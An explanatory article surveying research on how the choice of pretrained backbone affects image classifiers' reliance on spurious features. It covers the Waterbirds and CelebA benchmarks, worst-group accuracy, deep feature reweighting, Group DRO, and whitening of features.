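# How the choice of pretrained backbone affects spurious reliance in downstream classifiers

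## How can a classifier inherit a shortcut from a pretrained model?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as landbird or waterbird. People who build one usually adapt a network already trained on a large collection, often ImageNet with its thousand object classes, because they rarely have enough labelled pictures to train a good network from scratch. The classifier inherits a lot of useful knowledge about what things look like, but it can also inherit shortcuts, which are rules that hold for most of the pictures the original network was trained on and fail on others. For example, a classifier that recognizes ducks by the water behind them does well on ducks photographed on water but fails on a duck photographed on a lawn.

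### From pretraining to a finished classifier

The borrowed network is called the backbone, and its original training is called pretraining. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in much of this research, produces 2,048 features per image. The head, usually a single linear layer, computes a weighted sum of these features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) write the whole classifier as h(e(x)), where x is the image, e the backbone and h the head. The head receives only e(x), so it can't use any information about the image that the backbone discards.

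A linear probe keeps the backbone's features frozen and trains only a new head on them. Fine-tuning also continues to train the backbone on the new task, which takes more compute. Models pretrained on captioned images, such as CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP, also allow zero-shot classification, which requires no training on the task. The model converts the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into lists of numbers. The phrases' lists serve as the head, and the model predicts the class whose list is closest to the image's.

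### Groups, and why the average hides them

A core feature defines the class, like the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious feature, like the background, accompanies the class in the training data without defining it. Sorting the images by class and spurious feature gives groups, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers, over all training examples regardless of group. At the start of training, a group that makes up 1% of the data therefore contributes roughly 1% of the average loss.

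*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard test for this problem. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The same paper set up the other common test, which uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the class and gender as the spurious feature.

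| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

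A classifier that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%. The 240 images it gets wrong are all the images in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 0%. A classifier that uses only the bird and gets 95% of each group right has the same average accuracy but a WGA of 95%.

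In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so a classifier that uses only the background would get half the images right. But Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training data, and many later papers do the same. With this weighting, the same classifier scores 95% on the test set too. A high average computed this way is therefore no evidence that a classifier uses the bird.

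Real classifiers fall between these extremes. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM and got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA. With the same backbone, WGA fell to 21.3% when they used a much stronger penalty on large weights, and it was 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data. WGA therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the backbone, so comparing backbones across papers is risky. Newer backbones do much better without special treatment. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained linear probes on DINOv2, a family of backbones pretrained without labels, and reached a WGA of 72.7% with the smallest model and 92.8% with the largest.

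The shortcut in CelebA works a little differently. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, because most of the women are not blond. Gender still helps when a picture is unclear, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so "not blond" is a safer guess for a man. The classes are also imbalanced, so always answering "not blond" scores 85%. The ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 94.8% accuracy on average on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group. By 2022, Izmailov and colleagues had raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2% with a stronger backbone and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the head on data with equally many examples from each group.

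*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is another dataset that comes up often. It contains about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, generated with a text-to-image model. In the one-to-one version, each breed mostly has its own background in training and another breed's in the test. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other pair of breeds in the test. Both versions come in three levels of difficulty.

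In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) built the dataset of that name by sorting an existing collection of photographs into 12,868 sets by object and context. Its best-known task is telling cats from dogs, and at least two versions of that task share the same name. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,276 training images, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. *HSFM* (2026) trains on cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests both animals with shelves.

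### What the new training leaves in place

A classifier can inherit a shortcut from its pretrained backbone even when its own training data does not contain the shortcut. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a network on the result, and then trained new heads on other datasets without the squares. Adding the square to test images caused more errors in these classifiers than in classifiers built on a backbone pretrained without the squares. Fine-tuning the whole network weakened the effect but did not remove it.

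The same group also found natural cases, without a planted square. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, does not. The researchers laid a yellow disc or a chain pattern over the picture. This changed the answers of CIFAR-10 classifiers that started from an ImageNet backbone, but not those of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

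Salman and colleagues explain how this can happen with a linear example. Take a linear classifier whose weights w come from pretraining, and train it further by gradient descent. For a new example x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of class 1. Each step therefore moves w along some combination of the new examples. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, some directions lie at right angles to all of them, and along those directions w never moves. A sensitivity that pretraining left there is still there at the end. Deep networks are not linear, so this shows only why inheritance is possible; the experiments are what show that it happens.

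Salman and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on the yellow square by adding the square to the new data with no link to any class. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network, but some of the dependence remained when the backbone was frozen. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, likewise found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias and that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it. These results suggest that a linear probe is more vulnerable to inherited shortcuts than a fully fine-tuned network.

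### Three routes to failure

The yellow square was absent from the new data, but in Waterbirds the shortcut also predicts the label in the new data, which makes it harder to tell how much the backbone contributes to a failure. When a classifier mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird, the backbone may lack the core feature, it may represent the spurious feature more strongly than the core one, or the head may put bad weights on adequate features.

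If the backbone doesn't encode the core feature, so that e(x) is nearly the same for a gull and a crow in front of the same trees, no head can separate them, however well balanced its training data. Izmailov and colleagues checked this in 2022 by training heads on group-balanced data, using backbones that had never been trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining reached 88.2% WGA. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, reached 94%. They found the second result unsurprising because ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species.

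A core feature can also go missing later, during fine-tuning. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean data and on data with a built-in shortcut (they call it skewed), then recombined the parts. Write err(head, backbone) for the error on clean test images. The damage from the skewed data splits in two:

err(skewed, skewed) − err(clean, clean)
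= [err(skewed, skewed) − err(clean, skewed)] + [err(clean, skewed) − err(clean, clean)].

The first bracket is the error that a head trained on clean data would remove. The second, which they call core feature forgetting, is the error that would remain even with that head. Across four architectures, they could not attribute the shortcut to any single block of layers. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the core one. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore lack a core feature because training on skewed data did not develop or preserve it, regardless of which features the backbone started with.

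A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is present, if the spurious signal is stronger. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, model this with two noisy signals. The core features equal the label plus noise of variance σ²(core), and the spurious features equal the background (or gender) plus noise of variance σ²(spu). The ratio σ²(core)/σ²(spu) measures how much clearer the spurious signal is. They simulated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with a ratio of 100. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best small model had 28.5%. They argue that a model that fits every example has to memorize the exceptions to whatever rule it uses, and that training tends toward the rule with fewer exceptions.

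In Waterbirds, a rule that predicts the label from the background misclassifies 240 training images. If a backbone's bird features are so blurred that a rule based on them would misclassify 600, the background rule fits the training data better. If the features are sharp enough that the bird rule would misclassify only 50, the bird rule fits better. Real features do not divide neatly into two signals, but this simplified example shows how a better backbone could change which rule the classifier learns without any change to the training data.

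Some direct evidence indicates that the starting network matters in this way. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two copies of ResNet-18 on a dogs-and-cats task that contains a shortcut. In the copy without pretraining, the shortcut was more "available", meaning roughly that the network could pick it up more easily, and the predictions followed it. In the copy pretrained on ImageNet, the true label was more available throughout, and the predictions followed that instead. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so this task favors the pretrained copy. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a theoretical paper, includes the same idea in its definition of a stronger pretrained model, which needs fewer dimensions for the task and partly separates the core features from those that mark the group.

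The weights in the classifier's head also affect how much it relies on a shortcut. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, trained a linear probe on frozen ResNet-50 features and got a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 60.2% on Waterbirds. A head trained on the same features, but with equally many land and water backgrounds, reached about 83%. The backbone was identical, so the difference of about 23 points came from the head's weights. A linear layer could easily recover both the bird and the background from the features, but the two were mixed together. Keeping only the 100 features that responded most to the bird's part of the picture raised WGA to just 67.7%, while a linear remixing of the features, learned with group labels, raised it to 81.7%.

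*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how ordinary training usually arrives at such poor weights. Early on, the classifier uses the background to fit the majority groups confidently. The term σ(w·x) − y in the gradient above is then close to zero for those images, so they do little to move the weights toward using the bird. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the minority images, and the model overfits to them.

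### What a different backbone can change

Changing the backbone directly changes which features are available to the head and how strong each one is. The head's weights are learned from the new task's data, but they depend on those features, so the backbone can also have a large indirect effect on the weights. In the 2026 experiments of Rammohan and colleagues, retraining the head on balanced groups raised the smallest DINOv2 model from 72.7% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, but the largest only from 92.8% to 96.4%. The largest model gained less because its features were better, and ordinary training had already found nearly the right weights.

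Zero-shot classification is the exception, because the pretrained model also supplies the head. In the same experiments, OpenCLIP got a WGA of 46.9% on Waterbirds. It had no training on the task, so the 95-to-5 split in the Waterbirds training set cannot explain the low score. Cropping each image around its main object raised the WGA to 64.5%, which suggests that the background caused some of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may occur because "waterbird" is an unusual word in captions, though that is a guess.

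A backbone's pretraining data may help predict how its classifiers will behave, since a network trained on pictures of many bird species has a better chance of telling gulls from crows. The training objective may also matter. The network may have learned by naming labelled objects, matching pictures to captions or, in self-supervised training, using the pictures alone. Architecture may matter too, mainly whether the network is convolutional and builds up from small neighborhoods of pixels, or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them all to one another. Size is another possible predictor, and the DINOv2 models that Rammohan and colleagues used range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

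The rival explanation is that spurious reliance depends more on the mitigation method than on the backbone. One such method is Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Most work in the field has gone into these methods. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and they started from the same pretrained architecture, a ResNet-50, on all but one of the image datasets.

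## How is the backbone's share of the failure measured?

When a classifier does badly on its worst group, researchers can estimate how much of the failure comes from the backbone by keeping it fixed, training a new head on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, and measuring how far worst-group accuracy (WGA) rises. A large rise means that the backbone's features were adequate and the old head weighted them badly. If WGA stays low, the features are the more likely problem. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the standard method, deep feature reweighting (DFR).

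### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

DFR starts from a finished classifier, usually a pretrained backbone that someone has fine-tuned with ordinary training (ERM).

1. Discard the head and freeze the backbone.
2. Run the backbone on held-out images, which played no part in its training, and save the features. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset: keep every image from the smallest group and pick equally many at random from each of the others.
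4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on the features of that subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with fresh random subsets and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new head.

For two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1, each fit in step 4 chooses weights w and an offset b to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·e(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

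The first term is the average loss on the subset. The second, called an ℓ1 penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because each fit on Waterbirds uses only about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features, so many different heads would fit the images perfectly. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit heads on half of the validation set, pick the λ that gives the best WGA on the other half, and refit on the whole set.

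In a balanced subset, half the waterbirds stand on land, so a head can't use the background to predict the class. Retraining the head of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on such a subset raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because guessing from the background raises this average.

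### What the two scores measure

Base WGA is the score before the head is retrained, and DFR WGA is the score afterwards. Base WGA tests the whole classifier, as people would actually use it. DFR WGA tests how well a linear head can read the core feature from the backbone's output. Together they split the classifier's shortfall on its worst group:

100 − base WGA = (DFR WGA − base WGA) + (100 − DFR WGA).

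For the ResNet-50 above, that is 25.1 = 18.0 + 7.1. A better head removed 18 points of error, and about 7 points remained.

The split is approximate. Some of the remaining 7 points may come from fitting a head to so few images, or from known label errors in Waterbirds. The old head is also not solely responsible for the 18 points, because its weights depended on the backbone's features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also have evidence that does not involve a new head. They tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds on the normal test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its WGA was 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on the grey ones. They repeated this with a network trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, which scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks could recognize the birds, but the backgrounds in the normal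 images were overriding the information about the bird.

The two scores can be very far apart. In another of their experiments, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits whose color matched the class 99.5% of the time. Its base WGA was 0% and its DFR WGA was 80.4%. The same network trained without the color correlation reached 94.5%, so the correlation had also done some damage that a new head could not repair. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without pretraining had a similarly low base WGA of 6.9%, but its DFR WGA was only 53.9%. It had fewer than 5,000 training images and evidently never learned to recognize the birds well.

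Base WGA and DFR WGA can rank models in opposite orders. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA with different penalties on large weights. The model with no penalty had the lowest base WGA and the highest DFR WGA.

A variant, s-DFR, trains the balanced head to predict the spurious feature instead of the class. On Waterbirds, the head distinguished land from water with a WGA of about 91%. This is roughly the WGA for classifying the birds with the same kind of backbone, so both features are easy to decode. Fine-tuning did not consistently change this on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it made gender harder to decode from many of the models.

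A high s-DFR score is not a measure of spurious reliance, because the head can give the background no weight even when it is perfectly readable from the features. More generally, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a classifier trained to detect one concept also picks up other features that correlate with it, even in a setup designed to favor the concept alone. Balancing the groups removes the correlation between bird and background, but not correlations that nobody has labelled.

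### What Group DRO changes

Mitigation methods raise base WGA, sometimes by a lot, and DFR makes it possible to ask whether they do so by improving the features. The usual test case is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019. Write L_g for the average loss in group g, n_g for the number of training images in it and n for the total. The two training objectives are then

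ERM: minimize Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g
Group DRO: minimize max_g L_g.

Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so the objective is the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land whenever that loss is the highest. In practice, the algorithm keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest current loss. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

This objective alone does little for a network large enough to fit every training image, because once the loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst group left to improve. With the usual settings, Group DRO got the same WGA on CelebA as ERM, 41.1%. It reached 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every training image, and 88.3% with early stopping. On Waterbirds the three figures were 76.9%, 84.6% and 86.0%. Small groups also lose more accuracy between training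 and test. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant to tune, so that training gives small groups more weight.

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with ERM and with Group DRO, then measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) before and after replacing the head with DFR. ERM's WGA rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points disappeared after DFR, although the researchers had tuned only Group DRO for WGA.

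They found much the same on CelebA, satellite photographs, chest X-rays and two text datasets, and with simpler methods that reweight the loss by group or class size. After DFR, none of the methods beat ERM by more than one or two points. DFR did not improve the best Group DRO models, apparently because their heads were already close to optimal. In many Group DRO runs, WGA fell late in training and DFR could largely restore it, which suggests that the core features were still there and only their weighting had got worse.

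So these methods mostly change how the classifier weights its features and leave the backbone about as good as one trained with ERM. The gains from Group DRO and DFR therefore overlap almost entirely, so combining them helps little. A better backbone can reduce the part of the shortfall that neither method fixes.

Waterbirds alone is weak evidence for this. An ImageNet ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds already gets a DFR WGA of 88.2%, so training methods have little room to make the features better or worse. CelebA is a harder test. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% there from ImageNet features alone and 88.3% after fine-tuning with ERM, so the backbone learned a lot from the new data. Even so, Group DRO had no real advantage over ERM in the features it learned. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether another method aimed directly at the features could clearly beat ERM on the same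 backbone.

### Where the measure falls short

DFR needs group labels, so somebody must already know what the shortcut is. It may also need images that the dataset doesn't contain. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. A colored patch was stuck to the patient's skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To get a balanced set, they had to paste patches into 60 malignant validation images.

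Group labels also give the retrained head an advantage that most deployed classifiers lack. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gain comes from this advantage in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the head gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The WGA of a retrained head was close to that of a whole network trained with ERM at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. Most or all of the gain therefore comes from better group balance rather than from retraining the head. A classifier deployed without group labels is likely to perform closer to its base WGA than to its DFR WGA, even if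 the latter is high.

A high DFR WGA doesn't show that the new head has stopped using the shortcut, either. When Le and colleagues applied DFR, it set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it kept for the skin images responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The evidence is heat maps showing which parts of the image activate each feature, and Le and colleagues accept that such maps may be inaccurate.

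Their results also show why the definition of "worst group" matters. They define it as the group with the lowest accuracy under ERM, which was malignant lesions without a patch. DFR raised accuracy on this group from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. By the usual definition, DFR therefore raised WGA by 13 points, not 21.

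Deleting the spurious feature from the backbone's output to see what is left is hard, even when the feature is known, because backbones often mix, or "entangle", it with the core feature. Suppose a backbone outputs only two features, f₁ = bird + background and f₂ = bird − background, where bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. Deleting either feature leaves a mixture of bird and background. But f₁ + f₂ = 2 × bird, so a linear head can easily learn to use bird alone if its training data favor that.

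In 2023, Darbinyan and colleagues tested deletion on three backbones, keeping only the features that responded most to the bird. With the ResNet-50, deletion improved WGA when they kept between about 50 and 260 of the 2,048 features. With RegNetY, another convolutional network, it improved WGA when they kept 1,000 of 7,392. With DINOv2, it lowered WGA. No DINOv2 feature stood out as belonging to the bird or to the background, so deleting features could not cleanly separate the two.

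Linear remixing of the features beat every feature selection tested on both DINOv2 and the ResNet-50, but it needs group labels too. A test that deletes features one by one would also give DINOv2 a lower score because of how it arranges its information, even if it has more information about the bird than the other backbones.

DFR's ℓ1 penalty might cause a mild version of the same problem. It favors heads that use few features, which should suit a backbone that encodes bird information in a few features. None of these experiments tests that directly.

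### How the fitting of the head changes the score

Small choices in fitting the head change worst-group accuracy (WGA) by several points, even with the backbone unchanged. When Kirichenko and colleagues dropped the ℓ1 penalty from deep feature reweighting (DFR), WGA on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85%, while an average of three fits reached 88.6%.

Reusing balanced training images for the head, instead of held-out ones, lowered the score to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Fine-tuning had already fitted the backbone to the few minority images in the training set, so their features no longer looked like those of new minority images. Keeping the minority group out of fine-tuning and using it only for the head brought the CelebA score back up to 89.0%. A backbone that was never fine-tuned on the task should not have this problem, so using training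 images for the head would unfairly disadvantage fine-tuned backbones compared with frozen ones.

How the features are prepared can matter more than any of this. A probe usually has a penalty on the sum of its squared weights, which favors directions in which the features vary a lot. If the features vary five times as much along one direction as along another, a weight one fifth as large has the same effect on the output and adds only one twenty-fifth as much to the penalty. If the background varies most, which is plausible since it fills most of the picture, the penalty favors probes that rely on it.

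Whitening removes the advantage that high-variance directions have. It centers the features, then rotates and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Standardization, which is more common, rescales each feature separately but leaves the correlations in place, so a background signal spread over hundreds of correlated features can still add up to one dominant direction.

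In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and fitted new linear heads to the resulting features, without using group labels. Whitening the features raised WGA by 13.5 points over leaving them unchanged and by 23.6 points over standardizing them, so standardizing was about 10 points worse than leaving them unchanged. Whitening also helped on CelebA. The largest DINOv2 model beat the smallest by 20 points on Waterbirds with a linear probe, so how the features are prepared can matter as much as switching to a much larger backbone.

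Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is that negations such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, in which case there is no discount to remove. The effect of whitening can also depend on the backbone. On CelebA, it beat standardization with the ResNet-50 but only matched it with a vision transformer pretrained without labels. A comparison of those two backbones would therefore come out differently depending on whether the researchers used whitening or standardization.

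Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but those DFR scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the data split is different. In the usual validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The validation set in the whitening experiments is as skewed as the training data and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset contains at most 52 images, compared with about 500 for Kirichenko and colleagues. Hill and colleagues found that a difference in splits had already misled people about an earlier method, which appeared to improve WGA on Waterbirds without group labels. They attribute the gain to the method's use of the better-balanced validation images.

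The table collects results for one backbone, an ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuned on Waterbirds with ERM.

| Experiment | Base WGA | DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, usual settings | 60.0% | not measured |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Le and colleagues | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, usual settings | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, penalty on large weights ten times stronger | 24.1% | 88.0% |

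Base WGA varies by 51 points and DFR WGA by only 5, so DFR WGA is a much steadier measure of a backbone. But 5 points is almost as large as the gap Izmailov and colleagues found between the frozen ResNet-50 and the frozen ConvNeXt Large. DFR WGA also doesn't adjust for a backbone being better at everything. Effective robustness tries to correct for this by measuring accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

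A ranking of two backbones is therefore valid only if both get the same kind of head, fit on the same images with features prepared the same way. The rule for choosing settings must also match, because choosing the penalty or the stopping point by validation WGA uses group labels, while choosing by average accuracy does not. Comparisons within a single study, such as Izmailov and colleagues' comparison of 78 models on Waterbirds, can meet these conditions, but scores taken from different papers usually don't.

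## Do more accurate backbones do better on the worst group?

More accurate backbones mostly do better on the worst group if the head is trained on balanced data. With an ordinary head the link is weaker, and among the best models it can disappear. The main evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. They recorded each model's average accuracy, base WGA and DFR WGA, and checked how well average accuracy predicted the other two. They also ran 40 models on satellite photographs and 40 on chest X-rays. The satellite results were similar, but on the X-rays average accuracy hardly predicted DFR WGA at all.

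### Seventy-eight models, one recipe

The oldest network in the pool was AlexNet, a small convolutional network from the early 2010s. The others included ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, ConvNeXts in four sizes, and vision transformers from "small" to "huge". Most were pretrained to classify labelled images from either ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-22k. Some were pretrained on images without labels, and the plots also include networks with no pretraining.

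Izmailov and colleagues trained every model on a given dataset with the same recipe, making 100 passes through Waterbirds or 20 through CelebA. They took the learning rate and the penalty on large weights from earlier work and did not tune them, so no backbone benefited from more careful tuning than the rest. But they acknowledge that the recipe suited some of the vision transformers badly, so those models probably scored lower than they could have.

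The table gives the best-fit straight lines. The slope is the change in WGA, in points, associated with one extra point of average accuracy, and r² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. Average accuracy is the usual weighted average, always measured before DFR.

| Dataset | Score predicted from average accuracy | Slope | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Base WGA | 8.3 | 0.9 |
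| Waterbirds | DFR WGA | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | Base WGA | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | DFR WGA | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Average accuracy predicts base WGA fairly well over the whole pool, with an r² of 0.9. The typical error is still about a third of the spread between models, and base WGA varies by tens of points. For DFR WGA, the r² rounds to 1.0, so it is at least 0.95 and the typical error is less than a quarter of the spread.

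The bigger difference is in the shape of the trend. DFR WGA rises almost linearly with average accuracy, but base WGA does not. On Waterbirds, many models have a base WGA near 20%, and among them average accuracy has little to do with WGA. The same happens on CelebA among the best models, whose base WGA is between 40% and 50%. A line can still fit the whole pool well because the pool is wide enough to include AlexNet. That doesn't help someone choosing a backbone today, because they are choosing among the strong models, where the fit is worst.

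A ResNet-101 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet had the best base worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower base WGA. The fitted line would have put its base WGA about 3 points above the ResNet-101's.

After DFR, the most accurate models were also the best on the worst group. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds, up from 88.9% before DFR, and 92.2% on CelebA. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. The worst-group accuracy of these backbones after DFR was about what their average accuracy predicted, so they showed little effective robustness on the two datasets.

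### Why base WGA follows a curve

Some link between average accuracy and base WGA is automatic, because the average includes the worst group. In the Waterbirds training data, the two minority groups make up 5% of the images, so

average accuracy = 0.95 × majority accuracy + 0.05 × minority accuracy.

If two models do equally well on the majority images and differ only on the minority, a one-point gap in average accuracy means a 20-point gap on the minority. If one model is better by the same amount on every image type, a one-point gap in the average means a one-point gap on the minority. The fitted slope of 8.3 lies between these cases. At that slope, if the two minority groups are treated as one, each extra point of average accuracy would come with 8.3 more points on the minority and about 0.6 more on the majority.

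On CelebA, worst-group accuracy has little direct effect on average accuracy. Blond men are 0.9% of the training data, so a model that improves from 40% to 50% on them gains only 0.09 points of average accuracy. The gap in average accuracy between ConvNeXt XLarge and the ResNet-101 was eight times that, and must have come mainly from the other groups.

The automatic part of the fit should also matter less for DFR WGA, since the average accuracy comes from the old head and the WGA from the new one. Yet the fit is tighter, which is decent evidence that a property of the backbone, probably how clearly it encodes the core feature, affects both numbers.

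Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) also found this curve in *Accuracy on the Curve*. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets, including Waterbirds and the cats-and-dogs task from MetaShift. They always used ERM but varied the architecture, training length and settings such as the learning rate. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models fell along a curve they call a "moon shape". It appeared in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced.

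Three idealized classifiers illustrate why this might happen. One that guesses at random gets 50% on both the majority and the minority. One that uses only the background gets 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. One that uses only the bird, and never mistakes it, gets 100% on both. Moving from the first to the second raises majority accuracy and lowers minority accuracy, while moving from the second to the third raises minority accuracy and leaves majority accuracy at 100%. Real models follow a smoother curve. The Waterbirds cluster near 20% could be the bottom of that curve, where models mostly follow the background and differ in how well they handle everything else.

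Liang and colleagues found ranges in which higher majority accuracy consistently went with lower minority accuracy. They also point out that models don't have to fall on a curve. Randomly choosing which of two models answers each question gives a combined accuracy on the straight line between them, but ordinary training didn't produce models on that line.

DFR takes out most of the bend because the new head has no reason to use the background.

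### How much the pretrained features already supply

Fine-tuning can improve or damage a backbone's features, so the scatter plots alone cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also applied DFR to the same backbones before any fine-tuning. The table shows their main results, along with those of Kirichenko and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on CelebA.

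| Dataset | Backbone | DFR WGA, frozen | DFR WGA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | Best backbone in each condition | 88.3% | 92.2% |

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds added little or nothing for most backbones, so a ranking on Waterbirds largely reflects how well their pretrained features already represented birds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

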